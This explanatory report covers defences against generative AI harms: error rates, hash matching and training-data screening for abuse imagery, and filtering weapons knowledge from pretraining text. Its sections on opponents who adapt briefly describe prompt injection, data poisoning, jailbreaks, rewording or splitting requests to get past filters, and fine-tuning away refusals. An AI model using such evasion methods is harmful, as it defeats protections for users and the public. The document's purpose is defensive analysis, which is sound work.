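# Technical defences against generative AI harms: cleaning training data, securing models and detecting AI-made content

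## Matching a defence to a harm and counting its errors

Generative models are computer programs that learn from examples how to produce new text, images, audio or video. Chatbots, image generators and voice-cloning tools run on them. Some people use these tools to abuse, defraud or deceive others, or to get help with weapons. Engineers have built defences at three points: in the data a model learns from, in the model and the servers that run it, and in the text or media it produces. All these defences make mistakes, and most work against only some harms. Choosing among them requires some knowledge of the harm, of how developers build and deliver a model, and of how to count errors.

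### The main harms

The broadest current overview is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts. They found many well-documented cases of harm from AI-generated content but little systematic measurement. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, so published figures include only cases that someone noticed and reported, and many victims are too embarrassed or afraid to report.

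Sexual abuse imagery covers depictions of children and sexual images of real adults made without their consent. In *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, the Internet Watch Foundation (2026) reports identifying 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Its data page, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, puts the images alone at 4,586. In a study cited by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2.2% of more than 16,000 adults surveyed in ten countries said that someone had made fake intimate images of them. "Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a nude one, have also reached schools. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, reports a steep rise in such incidents and attributes it to freely downloadable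 video models and commercial providers with weak safeguards.

Impersonation and fraud depend on the same realism. A scammer can clone a relative's voice from a recording, or stage a video call with a fake executive who orders a transfer. The FBI's annual Internet Crime Report included a section on AI for the first time in its 25 years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and nearly $893 million in losses for 2025. That is about 4% of the almost $21 billion lost to all cyber-enabled crime, a total given in KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The true share may well be higher, since a victim who never suspects a cloned voice has no reason to mention AI.

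Deceptive text includes essays that students pass off as their own, phishing messages and propaganda. Readers are bad at recognising it. In one experiment that Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe, people mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for human writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. Large numbers of false articles do a little harm to each of many readers, whereas a sexual deepfake harms one identifiable person.

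Help with biological or chemical weapons is the least certain of the harms and potentially the most serious. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help a novice. By July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judged that models had outperformed PhD-level experts on some relevant benchmarks. It remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work still hinders an attacker.

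Hijacked AI systems are a different kind of problem because the user is often the victim. An AI agent is a model that can carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or access to files. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. An attacker can also act much earlier by planting material in the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning.

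The table matches these harms to the three points where a defence can act. "Output" means text or media that has already left the system, so a filter that checks an answer before the user sees it counts as a server defence.

| Harm | Training data | Model and servers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse imagery | Remove abuse images and other nudity | Refuse requests; screen prompts, uploads and results | Find and remove copies |
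| Impersonation and fraud | Little to remove | Restrict cloning of real people; watch for abusive accounts | Watermarks, provenance records, detectors |
| Deceptive text | Little to remove | Watch for organised campaigns | Watermarks, text detectors |
| Help with weapons | Remove specialised documents | Refuse requests; filter questions and answers; guard the weights | Too late to help |
| Hijacked AI systems | Keep out planted material | Limit what an agent may read and do | Too late for actions already taken |

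Cleaning training data is a weak defence against voice fraud because the recordings that teach a model to speak naturally also teach it to imitate people. Weapons knowledge is more concentrated, so removing the documents that contain it is at least conceivable, although some of them are also useful in medicine. Marks and detectors help when the harm depends on a false belief, as in a scam. They help much less with sexual images, which harm the person depicted even when every viewer knows they are fake. Similarly, UK law treats an AI-generated child abuse image as a photograph if it is realistic enough to pass for one.

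*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey of techniques by the US standards agency NIST, concludes that no single technique is a complete solution and that the value of each depends on the use. For instance, a detector that suits a trained analyst at a social media company may be of little help to the general public.

### How developers make and serve a model

Today's generative models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights, which together hold everything the model has learned.

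Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the web. Data filtering happens at this stage and removes selected documents, images or words before the model learns from them. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a language model typically practises predicting the next piece of a text. After each attempt, the training program shifts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The model goes through billions or trillions of examples this way, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers want to get the data right beforehand because starting again is very expensive, and nobody can simply delete a document's influence once training has spread it across the weights.

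Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller dataset. Developers show the model examples of good answers or reward the answers that human raters prefer, and they also teach it to refuse dangerous requests. A model that has learned to refuse a question may still hold the answer in its weights, so people who can alter those weights may be able to recover it.

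Most people use a larger system built around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, combines models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. The customer's request goes to the company's servers, and only the answer comes back. Because the company runs the model itself, it can screen requests and answers, keep records, close an abuser's account and fix a faulty safeguard for everyone at once.

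None of that holds for an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and change them. The developer may supply a filter, but users can leave it out, and further fine-tuning can remove the model's tendency to refuse. Only safeguards built into the weights come with the download. Their tamper resistance is how much work it takes to undo them by altering the model. A release is also irreversible, because a hosting site can take a model down but cannot delete the copies people have already saved.

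Open weights let researchers examine a model closely, let a hospital keep patient records on its own computers, and let people with little money adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. There are also intermediate arrangements. Some companies keep the weights private but let customers fine-tune the model through their service, and some developers publish weights without the training data or code, which is why "open-weight" is a more exact term than "open source". Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are now only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the ability, so the choice of whether to release weights matters more than it did a few years ago.

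### Scores, thresholds and base rates

Many of the defences in the table depend on a classifier, a program that scores an item and assigns it to a class such as "harmful" or "harmless". The item may be a training image, a user's question or a student's essay. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every item that scores above it.

The false positive rate is the share of non-target items that the classifier wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of target items that it misses. A teacher or moderator needs to know how likely a particular flag is to be right. That depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all items that belong to the target class.

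Suppose a university runs an AI-text detector on 10,000 essays, with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. If AI wrote 1,000 of the essays (10%), the detector catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human essays, so 9% of its flags are wrong. If AI wrote only 100 of the essays (1%), the same detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 human essays, so 52% of its flags are wrong.

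| Share written by AI | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 92% |

In general, with base rate *b*, false positive rate *f* and false negative rate *m*, the share of flags that are wrong is

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *m*)*b*].

When the target is rare, most flags are false alarms even if *f* is small, because innocent items far outnumber the target. Requests for help with weapons are presumably a tiny fraction of chatbot requests. If they made up one request in 100,000, a filter with the detector's error rates would raise more than a thousand false alarms for each weapons request it caught.

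Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the university required a higher score before flagging an essay, the false positive rate might fall to 0.1% while the false negative rate rose to 40%. At a base rate of 1%, the detector would then make 60 correct accusations and about 10 wrong ones. Only 14% of the flags would be wrong, but the detector would miss 40 AI-written essays instead of 10.

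Which trade-off is better depends on what happens after something is flagged. A company that scans web images for abuse material before training, as Amazon does, can tolerate many false alarms because wrongly discarding a photograph does it almost no harm. A false alarm does much more harm to a student who faces a disciplinary hearing. The student's risk also grows with each essay checked. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest essays and its errors were independent, a student who honestly wrote 20 essays would have an 18% chance of at least one false accusation.

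In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a detector that misjudges a person's style once will probably do so again. Barrett, Boyd and colleagues (2023) warned in *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*, a summary of an early workshop at Google, that a small average error can hide very large errors for some groups, such as people writing in a second language. In an extreme case, if a tenth of the honest writers belong to such a group, an overall false positive rate of 1% could mean 10% for them and zero for everyone else.

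### Opponents who adapt

All of this assumes that errors happen by chance. A tester can estimate the rate of such errors by running the classifier on a sample, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. This works as long as the items the classifier handles in use resemble those in the test, but an opponent has a strong incentive to use items that differ.

If a filter misses 10% of harmful requests in a test, someone who retries after each refusal has a 65% chance of getting through within ten attempts, assuming each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal. They reword the request, translate it, or split it into steps that look innocent on their own. A prompt that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak, and once someone publishes one, thousands of people can copy it without any skill. The miss rate from the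 test is therefore a poor guide to how often the filter will fail in use.

So testers need to measure how often a determined attacker succeeds with a stated amount of time, skill and access, rather than average over ordinary requests. They do this by attacking the system themselves. As Barrett and colleagues pointed out, a successful attack sets only a lower bound on what an opponent can do. A failed attack is even weaker evidence, since it may reflect the testers' limits as much as the strength of the defence. Access also matters, because an attacker who can query a detector freely can keep editing a text until its score drops below the threshold. A test on a fixed collection of texts would never reveal this.

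Safeguards still have some value. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues find that experts can still consistently get around the safeguards of leading systems, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes. The extra effort deters casual abusers and gives a company more time to notice persistent ones. However, attackers can avoid it by switching to another model. If a company's filters drive abusers to an open-weight model, misuse of its own service will fall, and its figures will look the same as if those people had given up.

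## Removing abusive and unsafe images from a training set

Anyone who collects billions of images from the web will collect some illegal ones. Developers of image models therefore screen a training set before they use it. They compare each file with lists of known abuse images, run classifiers over the rest to look for unlisted material, and have people review some of what these tools flag. They then delete the flagged files and report child sexual abuse material. US law requires companies that become aware of such material to report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police.

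Companies carry out these steps differently. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects accounts from companies that had signed child-safety commitments organised by the nonprofit Thorn. Google reports using both lists and classifiers. Mistral, a French developer, removes all nudity first so that its staff see as little disturbing material as possible. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, has people check every item, which is feasible only because the studios supply its data. Thorn did not audit any of these accounts. Portnoff and Simpson point out that a nudity filter cannot fully replace a search for abusive images, since sexualised images of children may contain no nudity.

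### Matching files against known images

The lists contain hashes, short strings of characters that a program computes from a file, rather than the images themselves. A company can compute the hashes of its own files and check them against the list without possessing the abuse images.

Cryptographic hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-1, depend on every bit of a file, so identical files always have the same hash and changing one pixel gives a completely different one. Comparing these hashes almost never produces accidental false matches, but it finds only exact copies. Websites routinely shrink or recompress uploaded pictures, and each new version has a different hash.

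Perceptual hashes depend on what an image looks like. One of the simplest kinds shrinks the image to a grid of 64 grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. Resizing the original changes few or none of the 64 digits. To compare two images, a program counts the positions at which their hashes differ (the Hamming distance) and reports a match if the count is below a threshold. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which large platforms use to find abuse images, is a more sophisticated tool of this type. According to *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on software for analysing child abuse cases, PhotoDNA recognises known images after resizing, cropping or colour adjustment.

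The tolerance that catches altered copies also lets in false matches, because two unrelated pictures can have similar patterns of light and dark. A strict threshold avoids most of these but misses heavily edited copies. *Dataset Collections* (2026) found this trade-off when looking for duplicates in collections of medical scans. A manual check of 5,000 image pairs showed that the study's threshold gave reliable matches but probably missed many related pairs, particularly the less similar ones.

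Making the lists takes a lot of human work. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list NCMEC shares with companies. At the end of 2025, that list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had access to it.

Neither kind of hash can find new material, whether photographed or generated, because the list covers only images that analysts have already seen. A second photograph of the same child in the same room may be too different from the first to match even a perceptual hash.

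Classifiers trained on abuse images are meant to fill this gap. Thorn's *Safer Impact Report 2026* states that its classifiers flagged more than 3.84 million files of possible new abuse material for its customers in 2025. Reviewers check such files, and the hashes of confirmed ones go onto a list that other companies can use to find copies. Classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching does, partly because they have to judge age. Metaphysic told Portnoff and Simpson that its tool for detecting sexual content was about 95% accurate and that its age-estimation tools were generally less accurate.

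### LAION-5B and its replacement

LAION-5B shows what can go wrong when this screening is too weak. LAION, a German non-profit, assembled the dataset from web data, filtered the links for illegal content and released it for research. It contained about 5.8 billion links to captioned images, which model developers downloaded themselves. Stable Diffusion, one of the most popular image generators, was trained on parts of the dataset.

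Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published that December, that the filters had failed. Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by combining perceptual and cryptographic matching with classifiers and a search for close neighbours, meaning images that a computer model places near a known abuse image. The last two methods found candidates that were not on any list, and outside organisations verified many of them. The researchers did not look at the abuse images. They sent the matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts had validated 1,008.

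LAION withdrew the dataset at once and spent eight months revising it. LAION (2024) reports that for the new version, Re-LAION-5B, it obtained 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus another list from Thiel. It had computed MD5 and SHA-1 hashes of the linked images in early 2023 for a different security purpose, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It found and removed 2,236 matches.

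LAION calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. But it is an upper bound only for exact copies of images LAION's partners already knew about. The search would have missed a known image that had been resized. The lists from the two child-protection organisations produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so nearly half of the 2,236 links must have been found only through Thiel's list, which came from a search that was not limited to exact copies.

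LAION concluded that current filters were not reliable enough to guarantee protection without such lists, but it still used a classifier as a second safeguard. It had noticed that almost all the matched images scored above 0.99 on an existing "unsafe" scale from 0 to 1. For the standard version of the new dataset, it removed every item that scored above 0.95 and had a suspicious caption. For a stricter version, it removed nearly everything that scored above 0.45.

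| What LAION removed | Links | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with known or suspected abuse images | 2,236 | 0.00004% |
| Total, standard version | 65 million | 1.1% |
| Total, stricter version | 176 million | 3.0% |

LAION also hid the 2,236 matches by removing millions of other links with them. Anyone with both the old and new datasets can compare them to see which links are missing, so removing only the matches would have given them a list of links to abuse images. People with old copies can use the same comparison to clean their data, but nobody can make them do so, and cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it.

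### Amazon's 2025 scan

In its 2025 report on child abuse material, Amazon says that it scanned "billions" of publicly available items for its training data and flagged 1,098,047 of them. It deleted all of these before training and reported them to NCMEC. They made up about 5% of the 21.3 million reports that the CyberTipline received that year.

Human reviewers later found that 99.60% of the flags were false positives, according to an April letter from Amazon (2026) to Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. The reviewers confirmed 4,376 items as abuse material, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

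The filter's false positive rate was low, even though most of its flags were wrong. If "billions" meant two billion, the filter wrongly flagged about 0.05% of harmless items, and if it meant five billion, about 0.02%. Wrong flags outnumbered correct ones because the base rate was far lower than the false positive rate. On the two-billion assumption, reviewers confirmed about one item in 457,000.

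The letter describes a search for known material, so the false matches probably came from perceptual hashing with a loose threshold. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that, according to a spokesperson, Amazon deliberately chose an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. Scale increases the number of false matches, because a program compares every file with every hash on the list. Two billion files and a list as long as NCMEC's would require about 24 quadrillion comparisons, so a million false matches would be one for every 24 billion comparisons.

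This was good enough for deletion, where missing an abuse image would have been a much worse mistake than losing a harmless one. On the two-billion assumption, Amazon lost about one harmless image in 1,800, which would hardly affect a model. The filter might have removed one kind of harmless picture much more often than others, which could do some damage, but at this rate the damage is likely to be small.

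The same filter was useless for reporting. NCMEC received about 250 reports for every real abuse image. For half of the reports to be right, the false positive rate would have had to be about 250 times lower. The reports also lacked information that investigators need. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) relays NCMEC's complaint that they did not include the file, its hash or where Amazon had found it. NCMEC told Grassley that "zero reports" from Amazon's AI division were actionable in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). In its defence, Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information about data from third parties.

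The reports also misled the public. NCMEC's reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it for images found in AI training data. In July 2025 the New York Times reported a surge in AI-generated abuse images, based on 485,000 reports from the first half of the year. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports, and Pfefferkorn points out that none of Amazon's concerned an AI-generated image. A US Senate press release repeated the mistake.

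The remedy is to treat deletion and reporting as separate decisions. A company can delete everything that scores above a low threshold and report only what a person has confirmed. Checking 1.1 million items at ten seconds each would take about 3,000 hours, which is manageable for a company of Amazon's size. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, by August 2026 Amazon had begun having people review detections from the public web before reporting them, and its reports now include the file and its source address.

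These figures do not measure how many abuse images the scan missed, because reviewers looked only at flagged items. A search for known material also cannot find unknown material at any threshold.

### Harmless images that combine into harmful ones

Removing every abuse image from a training set may not stop a model from producing new ones, because image generators can combine things that appear only separately in their training data. For example, a model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce abuse images. The companies in Portnoff and Simpson's report have therefore committed to addressing the risk of having both kinds of picture in one training set.

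One way to do this is to remove all sexual content, and another is to remove all images of children. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested removing images of children, because a child is easier to define than sexual content. They first compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in captioned images. The most sensitive method found 94% of the images with children, but it also flagged 35% of those without. In a dataset of two billion images, of which 7% showed children, it would miss more than eight million images of children.

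They then trained image models from scratch, with and without this filter. They could not legally or ethically test for abuse images, so they tested for images of a child wearing glasses instead. Filtering made these images harder to produce, and the children in them looked at least six years older. Still, someone trying different prompts needed at most 12 to get the target image with high probability. People with access to the weights could restore most of the lost ability by fine-tuning the model, and this could work even if the filter had missed nothing. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out children give limited protection to models that stay on a company's servers and none to open-weight models.

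It is unclear how well glasses stand in for sexual content. A model's training set may have contained many more images of people in glasses than sexual images, or fewer, which could make the combination easier or harder to generate. The models tested were also much smaller than commercial ones. Creţu and colleagues expect the filter to be less effective with larger training sets, since the same detection rate would leave more images of children in the data.

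The filter removed about 27% of the images in each dataset, though most of those removed probably showed no children. The resulting models had more trouble drawing playgrounds and young women. An earlier team had gone further and removed all pictures of people, which left its model unable to produce any images of people, harmful or harmless.

### How much filtering changes what a model produces

Removing a category that a model does not need should have fewer drawbacks. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing unsafe images in general, including nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. They did not study illegal material, so their results are not direct evidence about child abuse images.

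Friedrich and colleagues started with 7.94 million captioned images, nearly all made by other AI models. A classifier called LlavaGuard labelled 1.2% of them unsafe. The researchers removed these unsafe images to make a clean set, and duplicated them to make sets with 5% and 9.6% unsafe content. They also made smaller sets to separate the effect of the proportion of unsafe images from the effect of their number. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on each set with identical settings, then had each model produce 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts designed to bring out unsafe images. They used LlavaGuard to assess the results.

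| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
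| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |

More unsafe images in the training data led to more unsafe outputs, but the effect levelled off. Raising the share of unsafe images from zero to 1.2% increased the share of unsafe outputs by 4 percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. A developer therefore gains most from removing the last of the unsafe images, which are also the hardest to find. The whole effect came from adversarial prompts, and the overall figures are high because nine in ten prompts were adversarial. With harmless prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data, so ordinary users would notice no difference.

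The proportion of unsafe images mattered much more than their number. With 96,000 unsafe images in the training set, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the set held 7.9 million images, and 26.2% when it held one million. Sets of one million and 7.9 million with the same share of unsafe images gave similar results. The set of 100,000 did somewhat worse, perhaps because it was too small to train a good model. A filter that removes a fixed share of the unsafe images should therefore work about as well for developers with huge datasets as for anyone else.

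All the models trained for the same number of steps, so a model with a higher unsafe share also saw unsafe images more often. To separate the two effects, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model on a set with 0.6% unsafe images and then doubled its training time. Its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. This supports their view that the proportion of unsafe images matters, rather than how often the model sees them, although it was a single run.

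Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality, unlike removing images of children in the study by Creţu and colleagues. This is unsurprising because filtering removed only 1.2% of the images. It worked better for some categories than others. Nudity and sexual content varied most consistently with the share of unsafe training data, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to it. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4 points added by the first 1.2%.

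### Why a clean training set still gives unsafe images

The most important result is in the table's first row. A model trained without any images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time when given adversarial prompts.

One possible explanation was that LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by training a model only on images that four different classifiers all considered safe. This discarded another 14.7% of the images, but the unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%. Another possible cause was the use of AI-made training images, so they trained a model on about 1.5 million real photographs from the web, filtered with LlavaGuard. The unsafe rate rose to 23.1%.

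They also looked at the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that guide image generation. Developers usually take a finished encoder and leave it unchanged while they train the rest of the model, so it may bring in knowledge of unsafe things from its own training data. With filtering, replacing the standard encoder with SafeCLIP, which was trained to disregard unsafe meanings, lowered the rate to 9.6%. SafeCLIP helped less without filtering, when the rate was 13.0%.

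The encoder contributes to unsafe images, but it does not seem to be the only cause. Friedrich and colleagues calculated the average difference between the encoder's numbers for unsafe and safe prompts, and removed that component before generating images. The rate of unsafe images did not fall. They infer that the part of the model that draws the image can itself build unsafe scenes from safe elements, as Creţu and colleagues found with children and glasses. This inference relies on elimination, and the encoder could still contribute in a way too complicated for a single component to capture.

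It is also uncertain exactly how far cleaning the data can reduce unsafe outputs. Four classifiers labelled between 9.2% and 19.3% of the same clean model's outputs as unsafe, although all four rated it safer than the model trained on the original data. Chance in training also affects the results. When Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training with five random starting points, the clean model averaged 17.7% unsafe outputs and the original one 21.8%.

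Chance also affects whether a given prompt produces an unsafe image. In a test of 256 prompts, each run 16 times on the clean model, about 57% never gave an unsafe image, 2% always did, and about 40% did only some of the time. A user who gets a harmless image can often try again, so a company still needs filters on prompts and outputs.

Fine-tuning can undo part of the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers had labelled safe. Every model then produced unsafe images more often. The clean model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, almost as high as that of the model with 5% unsafe data before fine-tuning. The clean model was still safer than the others after fine-tuning, but the gap between it and the model with 9.6% unsafe data shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning made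 the models better at drawing realistic pictures of all kinds, including unsafe ones, though the experiment did not test this. Developers nearly always fine-tune a model before release, so a safety test on the pretrained model can make filtering look more effective than it will be in the finished product.

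## Removing dangerous knowledge from a language model's training text

Language models learn dangerous facts from their training text, much as image models learn to draw nudity from pictures. Keeping those facts out is harder than matching known photographs because there is no hash list of hazardous documents and the same instructions can be worded in many ways. Developers therefore rely on classifiers to identify hazardous text. They hope that a model trained without instructions for making a nerve agent will be unable to provide them, however cleverly someone asks.

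### How developers build and test a text filter

Developers first define the unwanted knowledge, usually in a written policy that also covers which related topics to keep. They then gather examples of harmful and harmless documents. Labelled examples of weapons text are scarce, so developers often have another AI model write or label examples.

They use the examples to train a classifier, which must use little computing power per document because it has to process an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of training text for that model, a token being a word or part of a word. One way to reduce the computing power needed is to search for suspicious words first and run the classifier only on documents that contain them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of biological knowledge, this kept the classifier's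 computing power below 1% of that used for training.

Next, the developers choose a threshold and remove everything that scores above it. To test the filter, they train two models from scratch that are identical except that only one is trained on filtered text. Without the unfiltered model, they couldn't tell whether poor results on weapons questions came from the filter or from something else, such as the model's small size. They test both models on the knowledge they want to remove and on the most closely related knowledge they want to keep, such as ordinary biology if the target is biological weapons. A filter that lowers both scores equally has made the model worse at science in general without targeting the dangerous knowledge.

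### Anthropic's experiment with weapons text

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried removing dangerous knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of classifier.

| Classifier | How it judges a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
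| List of names | Counts how densely names from a list of hazardous terms occur | Lowest |
| FastText | Weighs words and pairs of words, using labelled examples | Very low |
| Small fine-tuned model | Applies what it learned from labelled examples | Moderate |
| Large prompted model | Applies a written policy included in its prompt | High |
| Holdout loss | Checks whether a model specialised in weapons text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | High |

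The researchers had no labelled documents to compare the classifiers with, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. For the harmless documents, it answered ordinary biology and chemistry questions. For the harmful ones, a version of the model that does not refuse requests answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge.

Chen and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags):

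F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. If one document in 100 is harmful, a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall but only 1% precision, so its F1 is about 0.02.

The large prompted model had the highest F1, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running the large model on the whole training set would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small one instead. They tested it alone, alongside the list of names, and with the large model as a second step. For each filter, they trained pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They topped up the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models were trained on the same number of documents.

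Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. The two-step filter failed, and models trained on its output did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text. The classifier with the best F1 had made the filter worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples show what counts as harmful more clearly than a written policy does. The filter failed even though the synthetic harmful documents were answers to questions from WMDP, the same benchmark used to test the finished models.

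F1 can also mislead because it depends on the base rate. Suppose a classifier catches 96% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, its precision is 96% and its F1 is 0.96. If only one document in 1,000 is harmful, the same classifier has a precision of about 2% and an F1 of about 0.05.

Chen and colleagues chose the small model alone, with a threshold of 0.939. The filter reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, ordinary science, mathematics, prose and code did not drop significantly.

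The result is encouraging but not very precise. Each accuracy figure has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The unfiltered model also had little dangerous knowledge to remove. If a model guesses at random whenever it cannot answer a question, the unfiltered model's 33.7% accuracy means it could answer about 12% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model's 30.8% means it could answer about 8%. A large commercial model has far more of this knowledge, and this experiment cannot show how much of it a filter would remove.

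### Filtering tokens instead of documents

When an otherwise harmless document contains a dangerous sentence, filtering whole documents means either discarding the harmless text or keeping the dangerous sentence. Models can learn from even short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites this example in support of filtering individual tokens.

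Researchers have tried two ways to keep a model from learning unwanted tokens in its training text. Both rely on the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts a token. The training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. With loss masking, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context, but the program ignores the loss on them, so it never trains the model to produce them. With removal, the program also replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder, so the model does not see it. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from the unwanted tokens.

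Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. In models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents.

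Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford report that, for the largest model, token removal caused a "7000×" compute slowdown in medicine, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30×.

The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it seems to depend on extending a trend line well below the smallest model in the series. The computing power needed to train a model of this kind rises roughly with the square of its size, so the smallest model needed about 1/870 of the computing power of the largest. The figure also does not measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, increased that amount further by actively suppressing knowledge during pretraining.

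On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models did about as well as guessing. Their scores in other subjects stayed the same, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. On common health questions, the token-filtered models gave correct answers about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one of their answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

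It is unknown whether the trend continues in commercial models, which can be hundreds of times larger. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites another team that found the same pattern in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. However, Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses.

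### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that invents medical advice is unsafe, so developers would still want it to refuse questions about the removed subject. To test whether a model must know something about a subject to recognise it, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else.

The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other questions. Loss masking gave slightly fewer correct refusals than no filtering. The model with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

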